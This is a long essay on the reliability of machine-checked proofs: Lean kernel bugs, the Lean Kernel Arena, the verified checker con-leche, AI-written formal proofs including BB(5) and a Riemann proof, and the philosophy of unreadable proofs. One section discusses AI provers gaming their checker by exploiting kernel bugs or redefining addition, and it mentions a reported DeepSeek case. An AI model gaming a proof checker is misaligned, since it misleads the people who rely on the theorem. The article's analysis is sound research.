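Kumar's Collatz file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. The file relied on a different bug in each checker. Lean's official kernel never inspected one part of the file, and the old nanoda inspected that part but wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. A user with the current nanoda would have seen the disproof fail.

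De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but only for people who keep both checkers up to date. That seems right, but the calculation above assumes that the search for the second bug is independent of the search for the first, and the timing in July suggests that it may not be. Kumar believes that the two discoveries coincided by chance, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner proposed another explanation, that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had just become available.

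If Breitner is right, bugs in unrelated programs will tend to be found around the same time, when a better model comes out. Suppose that each of two checkers has a known but unrepaired bug for ten days in a year. If the two periods fall at random within the year, they overlap for about seven hours on average, but if they fall at random within the same month, they overlap for about four days. Using two checkers therefore gives the least protection when people are searching hardest for bugs, even if the checkers' code is entirely independent.

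### A public arena of checkers

Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, in January 2026, before the July bugs. It runs every checker on the same collection of valid and invalid exported proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. By late February it included five checkers. Breitner (2026) reports in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion in the Lean community's chat, that writing the tests had already exposed problems in both established external checkers.

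By late November there were 36 checkers, including versions in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and 97 invalid proofs to test them on. Twenty-seven checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine, none of which comes with Lean, each accepted at least one.

Those nine checkers are interesting mainly because their mistakes overlap. Six of them accept the same invalid proof. Some of the six are variants of one program, but checkers with different names and languages also share mistakes. For example, metalean-fast, which is written in Lean, accepts five invalid proofs, and nanoclo-fortran accepts six. They have three of these in common, whereas we would expect about 0.3 (5 × 6 / 97) if their mistakes were independent.

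This is probably because some parts of Lean's logic are harder to implement than others. All three shared mistakes are in tests whose names refer to nested definitions, the feature behind the Collatz bug. The Arena's invalid proofs are also chosen to probe difficult features, so the overlap is probably larger than it would be for bugs in general, though someone searching for a bug would probe the same features.

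A perfect score is also limited evidence, because the tests, which include the known exploits, catch only bugs that somebody thought to test for.

Checkers can also share mistakes because there is no full specification. In January, James E. Hanson noticed that the Arena marked nanoda down for accepting a declaration labelled as a theorem whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody could use this to prove anything false, but Bailey added the missing check, and Breitner explained that checker authors had little besides the official kernel to go by. A programmer who imitates that kernel in every doubtful case may well copy one of its errors. The Arena now lists 30 tests as corner cases with no expected outcome.

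Another approach is to simplify the logic. In a project called the Kernel Logic Renovation, Arthur Adjedj and others are revising Lean's rules to make checkers easier to write. Adjedj is also working on smaller kernels. Having fewer complicated rules should leave fewer places for mistakes, including ones that checkers share, although any revision could introduce new mistakes.

### con-leche, a checker with its own proof

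Testing can find bugs in a checker, but ruling them out requires a proof that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards such a proof with lean4lean for years. In July 2026, Breitner decided to look for a faster way.

Breitner first asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified every step it took within a simple system of set theory. Any proof it accepted would then be safe, even though the checker as a whole had not been verified. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build all the justifications and repeat checks that an ordinary checker can skip. Breitner abandoned it but kept a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated inductive types from a handful of basic ones.

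con-leche followed, and by mid-October it came with Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to every Lean type and an element of that set to everything of that type. Since a proof is a term whose type is the statement, it corresponds to an element of the statement's set. The statement `False` has no proofs by definition, and its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to contain an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

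This covers both programming mistakes in the checker, such as the one behind the Collatz disproof, and flaws in the logic that it implements. The proof still rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What would go wrong otherwise | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The set theory used for the model is consistent | The theorem would guarantee nothing | Long experience with set theory |
| The official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche | con-leche might have a bug after all | Other checkers can check the same proof |
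| Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly | The running program might differ from the one in the proof | con-ron, a version in Rust |

Proving Lean's logic consistent requires a set theory stronger than the usual one. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall the result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms with the axiom of choice, is consistent together with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any exist. Most set theorists are comfortable assuming that ZFC is consistent with these cardinals, and something like this assumption is unavoidable because Gödel's theorem applies to Lean's logic as it does to ZF.

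Bresolin and Mamino also show that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The value of BB(5) can be written as such a statement.

Using Lean's official kernel to check a proof about its own replacement is somewhat circular. This would cause a problem only if the official kernel had a bug and Claude's proof about con-leche exploited it. Separate checkers make that less plausible. Both nanoda and lean4lean accept one of the Arena's tests, a large export named con-leche that presumably contains the program and its proof.

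The compiler and runtime are the weakest point, given April's buffer overflow and September's string function. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method. Because the two programs have the same design, comparing their results would be a poor way to catch a mistake in the method, but the proof covers the method. It doesn't cover the compiler and runtime, and con-ron depends on different ones from con-leche.

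Verification did not make the checker slow. De Moura reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. However, it declines some inputs that it doesn't support, including six of the Arena's 150 valid proofs. It neither accepts nor rejects these inputs, so users have to rely on the other checkers for them.

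Since version 4.35.0, a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs a project through nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel. It also runs a variant of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory is corrupted, since an ordinary program might continue and return a wrong answer. In October, de Moura expected Carneiro's proof about lean4lean to be complete within a few months.

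### Do AI provers exploit bugs without being asked?

Some mathematicians worry less about attackers than about the AI systems that write the proofs. If training rewards an AI system whenever Lean accepts its output, a proof of `False` gets the same reward as an honest proof, and it can be used to prove any theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, argues that AI-written Lean code carries real information once people have run certain tests on it. The post also sets out a more pessimistic argument, which it does not fully accept: Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, AIs will look for shortcuts, and so a Lean proof tells us little.

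Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that the concern was theoretical. He had "not yet seen" an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Few people are better placed to notice such attempts, but his experience can't cover what happens inside AI companies during training, where provers make most of their attempts and nobody reads the output.

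An older case is close to a counterexample. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, May 2025) mentioned an incident with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as a subtle example of how Lean can be "tricked". Whether it counts depends on what "try to exploit" means. A prover trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs may repeat any pattern that passes, without anything like a plan, though the difference hardly matters to someone who relies on the theorem.

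So far, provers have also had easier shortcuts than exploiting a bug in the kernel. Rute gives a two-line file that redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts this, because 1 × 0 is 0, and at the time neither lean4checker nor the list of axioms revealed the substitution. Comparator is designed to catch substitutions like this. As more people use it, these easier tricks stop working, and kernel bugs become a relatively more useful way for a system under pressure to produce something that passes.

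But exploits of this kind are hard to hide for long, because a false proof that depends on a bug fails as soon as someone runs it through a repaired checker or one that never had the bug. The Collatz disproof was public for three days before Gopinathan isolated the fault. Breitner's observation therefore applies most strongly to proofs that many people have rechecked with several programs, such as those in Mathlib or, since November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

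A proof checker's acceptance is much weaker evidence when nobody has rechecked the proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 325 of them (45%) included some Lean code. As of 12 November, according to Xena, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on them.

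## How much of a large formal proof can AI write?

mxdys completed Coq-BB5 in 2024 without AI code completion. Blanchard and colleagues think it unlikely that contributors used it for the earlier deciders either, because most of those predate mature versions of such tools. AI came in later, when they were preparing their paper and had it translate some of the Rocq code into Python to help them understand it.

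AI could not have written much of the proof at that time. In 2024, Teodorescu, Baudart and colleagues tested AI systems on the first 100 lemmas (intermediate statements with their own proofs) of the BB(4) proof, a smaller relative of the BB(5) proof in the same repository. The success rate was 58%. Less than two years later, one model proved nearly every lemma in the BB(4) proof.

### Filling in the lemmas

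In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) describes experiments he ran with Yannick Forster in February. In the largest one, Claude Opus 4.6 received the structure of the BB(4) proof and the statements of 260 lemmas, and had to prove them. It proved 258 with no human input after the prompt.

Claude received what Stérin calls the architecture of the proof, and choosing an architecture can be the hardest part of a proof. Suppose we want to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If we assume only that the sum is a square for n, we can't conclude that it is a square for n + 1, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to an unknown square doesn't always give another square. The proof works if we claim instead that the sum is exactly n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Once someone has written down this stronger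 statement, the rest takes one line. For BB(4), mxdys had already made choices of this kind.

The BB(4) proof is also easier than the BB(5) proof. Deciders settle every four-state machine, so Claude didn't have to prove anything like the result on Skelet #17.

The original proofs were online, and in early runs Claude searched the internet when it got stuck on the two lemmas it never proved. Stérin then blocked its web tools and two common download commands. He also disguised and shuffled the proof before giving it to Claude, without saying what it was about, but Claude worked out that it was BB(4).

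Claude estimated from the log that the run cost about $234, or roughly 90 cents per proved lemma, but Stérin did not know whether this was correct. By that estimate, the run used about 105 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 97% of them from rereading the growing conversation. Claude's output was only 438,000 tokens.

In the discussion that followed, Snir Broshi objected that the published proof was probably in Claude's training data. Stérin agreed that it most likely was, but replied that only four of the 258 proofs matched the originals, each one or two lines of routine code, and that Claude's proofs were 20% shorter on average. Broshi then looked at five of the shorter proofs and found that Claude had shortened them mostly by putting several commands on one line. Stérin did not expect many of the others to contain a really different argument either.

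A model can remember how a proof goes without reproducing its text, so these comparisons cannot show how Claude would have done on 260 new lemmas. The other experiments are better evidence on this point, because Stérin was confident that nobody had put their solutions online:

| Task | Architecture supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An 18-page assignment from a course taught in autumn 2025 | Yes | Completed |
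| A theorem linking proofs in constructive arithmetic to computer programs | Yes | Completed, including a tedious lemma that the people who set the problem had given up on |
| A proof in Lean that a particular Fractran program never stops | No | Completed, with intermediate lemmas that Claude chose |

Fractran is John Conway's programming language, in which a program is a list of fractions. We start with a whole number, multiply it by the first fraction on the list that gives another whole number, and repeat with the result, stopping when no fraction works. If the fractions are 3/2 and 2/3 and we start with 2, we get 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on forever. Nobody had analysed the program that Claude received, so it had to find the argument as well as write it in Lean.

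One Fractran program is a small sample. Kevin Buzzard also suggested that the experiments might show only that Claude was good at theoretical computer science, and asked for tests in other fields. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the 12 problems of a mathematics competition for university students in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*. With Rocq tools but no internet access, the model proved ten of the problems.

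Competition problems come without intermediate lemmas, and this run used about 1.9 billion tokens, or 190 million per solved problem, compared with about 400,000 per BB(4) lemma. The comparison is rough, because a competition problem may need a much longer proof than a lemma, and the total includes work on the two failures. But it suggests how much effort a good architecture can save.

### A second proof of BB(5), in Lean

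Translating a complete formal proof requires no new mathematics, but every step has to work in a different system. Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean in July 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki, everything except the proofs for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 was ready by 14 July. The proof for Skelet #17 followed on 16 July, and the last one, for Skelet #1, on 25 July.

The wiki gives these dates but not the Lean proof's length, axioms or reviewers. It also omits how Lean carries out the enumeration, which affects how much the translation adds. Coq-BB5 depends on Rocq's fast compute engines, and Blanchard and colleagues describe Rocq's computing abilities as arguably the most developed of any proof assistant. A Lean proof could run the computation in the kernel, which would probably be slow, or use compiled code, which external checkers cannot confirm.

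Checking a proof in a second proof assistant mainly protects against faults in the first. BB(5) has now been checked in both Rocq and Lean, whose kernels are different programs with different rules, so they are unlikely to share a bug.

When Claude finished the translation, Lean's kernel still had the bug that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Ordinary Lean files could not trigger the bug, so it is unlikely to have affected the translation, and anyone can rule that out by checking the files with a repaired version of the kernel.

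The translation adds much less confidence that the theorem is about the real BB(5), because its definitions came from the Rocq proof. If mxdys had written "some" where the definition of an upper bound needs "every", a faithful translation would have the same fault, and Lean would accept it too. An unfaithful translation could also introduce a new fault. Forster and Zimmermann's review covered only the Rocq statement, so people still need to read the Lean one. A more independent check would be to define BB(5) in Lean from Radó's rules, without looking at the Rocq file, and then prove that this definition agrees with the translated one.

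### New results on busy beavers

Contributors have also used AI on machines and programs that nobody had settled before. BusyBeaverWiki records the first of these results from 2026, and its later newsletters record the others:

| Month | Result | Contributor and AI | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The last 140 Fractran programs of size 21 never halt | Jason Yuen, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tentative |
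| July | One six-state holdout settled | mxdys, a language model | Proved in Rocq |
| August | Value of BBB(4), a variant of BB(4) | carrino, Claude | Proved in Rocq |
| August | 20 six-state holdouts settled | mxdys, a language model | 2 confirmed, 18 under review |
| September | 21 of the 60 holdouts with two states and five symbols settled | prurq, Aristotle and GPT-6 | Claimed |

BBB(4) is a value of Scott Aaronson's Beeping Busy Beaver function, which measures how long a machine can run before it permanently stops using one of its states. The machine doesn't have to halt. Nick Drozd found the four-state champion, 1RB1LC_1RD1RB_0RD0RC_1LD1LA, in 2021. As *New Busy Beaver Turing Machine program* explains, this machine leaves its tape blank after 32,779,477 steps. One step later it enters state D with the tape still blank. There it replaces each 0 with a 1, moves left and stays in D, so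 it never uses another state.

The value is therefore at least 32,779,478, compared with 107 for BB(4). The proof that no machine does better had to cover machines that the ordinary enumeration can skip, including this champion, whose table has no undefined entry. BusyBeaverWiki reports that carrino solved the last cases with Claude on 2 August, in a proof that Rocq checks. Drozd had already supplied the champion, so the remaining work was to rule out every other machine, as it was for BB(5).

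For six-state machines, mxdys has used a language model. Besides the 20 proofs in the table, BusyBeaverWiki credits the model with 32 other Rocq proofs and with helping to find settings that let existing deciders settle ten more holdouts. Searching for settings is a particularly safe use of AI because a decider's soundness proof covers every setting.

A decider written by AI needs its own soundness proof. In August, a contributor called -d used Claude Opus 4.8 to write two deciders for Fractran programs of size 23, potentially reducing the holdouts from 21,233 to 694. For size 24, BusyBeaverWiki lists 231,432 holdouts without AI-created deciders and 10,838 with them. Keeping both totals is sensible because, without a soundness proof, the lower one depends on code that might contain a mistake, as Georgiev's count did in 2003.

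A Lean proof doesn't automatically fit into this work, because the community's verified lists rely on Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)*, the contributor mammillaria used Aristotle in April to formalise one of the community's puzzles and its solution in Lean, and mxdys then took up the result.

AI also helped with machines built to test a system of axioms. In a November post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the wiki's report that the contributor svennik-alt-account used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative to the usual set theory, is inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra also produced the idea for a new result about New Foundations, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned the argument into Lean code.

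The result shows that NFU, a close relative of New Foundations, can interpret New Foundations if we add an axiom stating that an infinite set exists. This means that we can translate every theorem of New Foundations into a theorem of the extended theory, so a contradiction in New Foundations would give a contradiction there too. As the wiki describes it, the Lean proof is about the two theories, so someone also has to verify that the 192-state machine carries out the intended search.

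This machine shows that New Foundations, if consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(192). It does not improve the limit for ZF discussed earlier, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed busy beaver problems as a benchmark for machine intelligence. In the discussion of Stérin's experiments, Joseph Myers argued that whole values of BB(n) are too coarse a scale, because the difficulty rises steeply from one to the next. He thought the unsolved six-state machines, called holdouts, might work better, since they probably vary widely in difficulty. Timothy Chow was less convinced because, in his experience, these problems rarely draw on well-developed fields such as geometry or algebra, and a machine without an elementary solution is usually out of reach. If he is right, AI's success with holdouts shows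 skill at long, intricate arguments but may not predict how well it does elsewhere in mathematics.

### When AI plans the proof as well

Stérin concluded in February that people could now focus on a proof's overall structure and leave the details to an AI model. Within months, AI was also planning large proofs.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes a research paper and a separate file stating the target theorems, divides the paper's argument into lemmas, and proves them in Lean. In a test on two papers about Erdős problems, it proved all seven theorems. The resulting proofs contain 302 lemmas and theorems in 27,093 lines, almost exactly the length of the main part of Coq-BB5. The papers supplied the mathematical arguments, though an AI agent called Aletheia, based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, had found the main case of one theorem on its own.

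In August 2026 Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that the model worked largely on its own for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote, cross-checked and proved the intermediate statements.

Having agents check these statements makes the work more efficient, but readers don't need to rely on those checks. Nobody can prove a false intermediate statement, and a true but useless one won't help prove the theorem. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to mean what people think they mean. This is unusually easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem because it is about sums of powers of whole numbers.

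Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and Claude's agents built on Mathlib and two earlier formalization projects, one of them at Imperial College London. Even so, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that the achievement had "hardly caused a stir" and that people no longer needed to write Lean code themselves.

AI succeeds less often when nobody has supplied an argument. In 2026, the AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (9%). Newer systems have helped to solve much harder problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose Lean proof the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Without a count of failed attempts, however, these successes don't show how often such attempts work.

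### What people still did

The division of work varied from one project to another:

| Task | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Proving stated lemmas | Proved 258 of the 260 for BB(4) | Prepared the files and wrote the prompt |
| Translating a formal proof | Rewrote the BB(5) proof in Lean | Wrote the original in Rocq |
| Finding settings for a decider | Helped to settle ten six-state machines | Wrote the deciders |
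| Choosing intermediate statements | Did so for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Fractran program | Did so for BB(4) |
| Stating the final theorem | Carried over the BB(5) statement from Rocq | Wrote the one line for Fermat's Last Theorem and the original BB(5) statement |

People also chose most of the targets and decided which results to accept. They stated or approved the final theorem themselves, partly because the kernel cannot detect mistakes in a theorem's statement.

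Understanding the proof can become a separate job that people do after the kernel has accepted it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle then formalised in Lean. The draft needed a rule that assigns a different pair of objects to each element of a set, to show that the set has no more elements than there are pairs. The researchers noticed only after the formalisation was complete that ChatGPT's rule could assign the same pair to two elements.

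This puzzled the researchers, because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had filled the gap by replacing the rule with one that worked. The theorem was correct, but until then its only correct proof was in code that none of them had read closely enough to notice the change. They put Aristotle's rule into the published argument.

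## What do we know when a proof is too long for anyone to read?

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about proofs that nobody can read in full ever since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the problem to Francis Guthrie, who noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England.

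Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and argued, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer then confirmed that any map containing it can be shrunk so that, if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are enough for the original. Four colours must be enough for the smaller map, because the original was the smallest that needed five, so they are enough for the original too, which is a contradiction. The computer needed more than 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

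### Did the computer make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it partly did. People expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable, three features that Lawrence Paulson, a developer of proof assistants, also discusses in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can go through all of it and check each step. Tymoczko's argument was roughly this:

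1. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the proof, and nobody can.
2. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway, because they trust the computer and its program.
3. That trust comes from experience, like a physicist's trust in a measuring instrument.
4. Mathematicians therefore know the theorem only a posteriori (from experience), not a priori (by reasoning alone).

The slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* reproduce a passage in which Tymoczko concludes that our knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". If he was right, people had to give up the belief that mathematics has no empirical content. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira say the proof caused a commotion mainly because it could not have existed without computers.

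Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

Other critics argued that by Tymoczko's standard, much of traditional mathematics would be empirical too, and the computer would have changed nothing fundamental. Someone who checks a 200-page proof by hand has to trust their memory of page 10 when they reach page 150, and usually trusts theorems from papers they have never read. This trust also comes from experience.

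A later reply is that people have to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the one that finds it, as with the certificates in Coq-BB5.

The critics seem right that the difference is one of degree. People have always relied on fallible instruments, including their own memories, so what matters in practice is which produce fewer errors. In the proof of the four-colour theorem, the hand-drawn part turned out to be a serious weakness.

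### Formal proofs of two disputed theorems

A message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *Question about theoretical physics*, passes on a report that someone tried to verify all of Appel and Haken's work and found many small errors in the diagrams. According to *the four color theorem* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, a number of details had to be fixed. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas eventually found it easier to prove the theorem again, using the same general strategy and a new computer program, than to check the original proof.

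The computer scientist John McCarthy thought the remedy was to use computers more. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), he proposed running a program once and proving that the theorem is true if the program answers "yes". A proof checker could then check that proof. Coq-BB5 fits this description closely.

In 2000, Gonthier began by proving part of the code for the four-colour theorem correct. This showed only that the code met its specification, which might itself have been wrong. Gonthier therefore formalised the whole proof, finishing in 2005. Readers then had to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

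Tymoczko's argument still applies, since people still trust a computer to run the kernel. But people have tested Rocq's kernel on many unrelated proofs, whereas Appel and Haken's program had one purpose and few readers.

The same problem arose when a journal reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, using computers to check some 23,000 inequalities, a step Buzzard describes in *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations.

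Hales responded by leading a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long.

In both cases, people understood the main argument before anyone formalised it, and the formal proof removed the remaining doubt. With AI, the formal proof can come before anyone understands the argument. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and took eleven days. At the Kepler project's pace, it would have taken about 500 work-years.

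### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ(s), is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for any s above 1, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

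On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note, with no accompanying paper, announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

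Instead, he released 175,187 files of Lean code. They contain about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Mathlib, the library the proof builds on, has 2.5 million lines. Someone reading one line of the proof every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need more than eleven years to finish.

The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, where a zero repeated m times counts as m zeros. If such a polynomial vanishes m times at each of N points, N can be at most d/m, so a large m gives a strong limit on the number of points. For ordinary whole numbers, "vanishing m times" has no obvious meaning. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it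 with a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

### Four questions, answered in a day

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone assessing an AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in a joint statement on 21 November:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
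| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Yes. Comparator and con-leche matched it to a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | No sign of one. Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

The statement was unusually easy to confirm. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it long before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement requires every s with ζ(s) = 0 to have real part 1/2, except for the negative even integers and s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Mathlib assigns it a value.

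Other recent results are much harder to assess. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. For about 38 of the papers that OpenAI released in October, the accompanying Lean code does not state the main theorem.

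Volunteers also found a way to avoid relying on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function for the Riemann proof. They combined the proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which was already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The combined proof passed Comparator too. Robin's inequality states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln ln n. Readers can check this statement without knowing any complex analysis.

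The proof was harder to compile than to state. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first person to compile it, shortly before noon on the day of the release. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon followed a few hours later.

The kernel question needed particular care because, as Maier explains, some of the code skips the checks that Lean usually makes before passing a proof to the kernel. July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also reached the kernel without those checks. Four independently written checkers accepted the Riemann proof. By the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had replayed every file, but it was still checking the complete exported proof. The kernel stage of Comparator, which Buzzard was waiting for, was also still running. The communities announced their "full confidence" before all the planned checks had finished.

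A much shorter proof soon made those remaining runs less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short edition proves the same five theorems and that all six kernels in Lean's strictest check accepted it after five hours. That run, at the University of Waterloo, was not sandboxed, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

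The short version's 76,000 lines are about twice the length of Coq-BB5, counting the proofs Coq-BB5 took from busycoq. So the original was long largely because of how Claude had written it. Reading the short version at five seconds a line would take less than three weeks, but a person reading that fast would understand little of it.

### Assurance that the theorem is true

Many people already accept the checked proof as knowledge. Maier cites Sutherland's view that the chance of anything "fishy" is approximately zero. Paulson argues more generally that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, so they can reasonably trust some software too.

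Another proof that appeared on 20 November shows that experts can read a proof closely and still have little assurance that it is correct. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo may be able to repair them, but an expert's months of reading had given less certainty than a day of running Lean.

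The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a more serious objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They value proofs because a proof gives reasons that do not depend on testimony, so in principle anyone can check it without trusting another person.

BB(5) meets this standard fairly well, since a reader with a suitable computer can check it in under an hour. Few people could do the same with Alpöge's files. When Buzzard tried to compile the somewhat shorter proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Most people who accept the Riemann proof therefore rely on testimony from Sutherland, Rubinstein and others, who work at several institutions, used different programs and published their results. The short version also makes it practical for more people to check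 the proof themselves.

For some purposes, assurance is enough. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they hold if it is true, whether or not anyone can explain why it is. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This makes Gary Miller's 1976 method a proven test for primes, and people can use it without knowing anything about theta lifts. An odd number n is prime if it passes the test for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is at most about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number.

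### An explanation of why it is true

The BB(5) paper appeared about a year after the formal proof. Readers can learn from it why each decider is sound and why Skelet #17 never halts. But the only reason they will find for BB(5) being 47,176,870 is that one machine halts after that many steps and no other halting machine runs longer. There may be no deeper reason. Thomas, who had helped to prove the four-colour theorem again, similarly described it in 1998 as "not yet fully understood".

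Number theorists expect much more from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?", to which the Lean code contains no answer. Radziwill also called some statements in Alpöge's four-page note "nonsensical".

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. They argue that a real solution needs both. They also accept that an intelligible argument can cause trouble if it is incomplete. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for certain three-dimensional spaces, where critics complained that the incomplete proofs had become an obstacle for other mathematicians. The Kepler conjecture had an intelligible argument but lacked logical certainty,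 whereas the Riemann hypothesis now has the certainty but lacks an intelligible argument.

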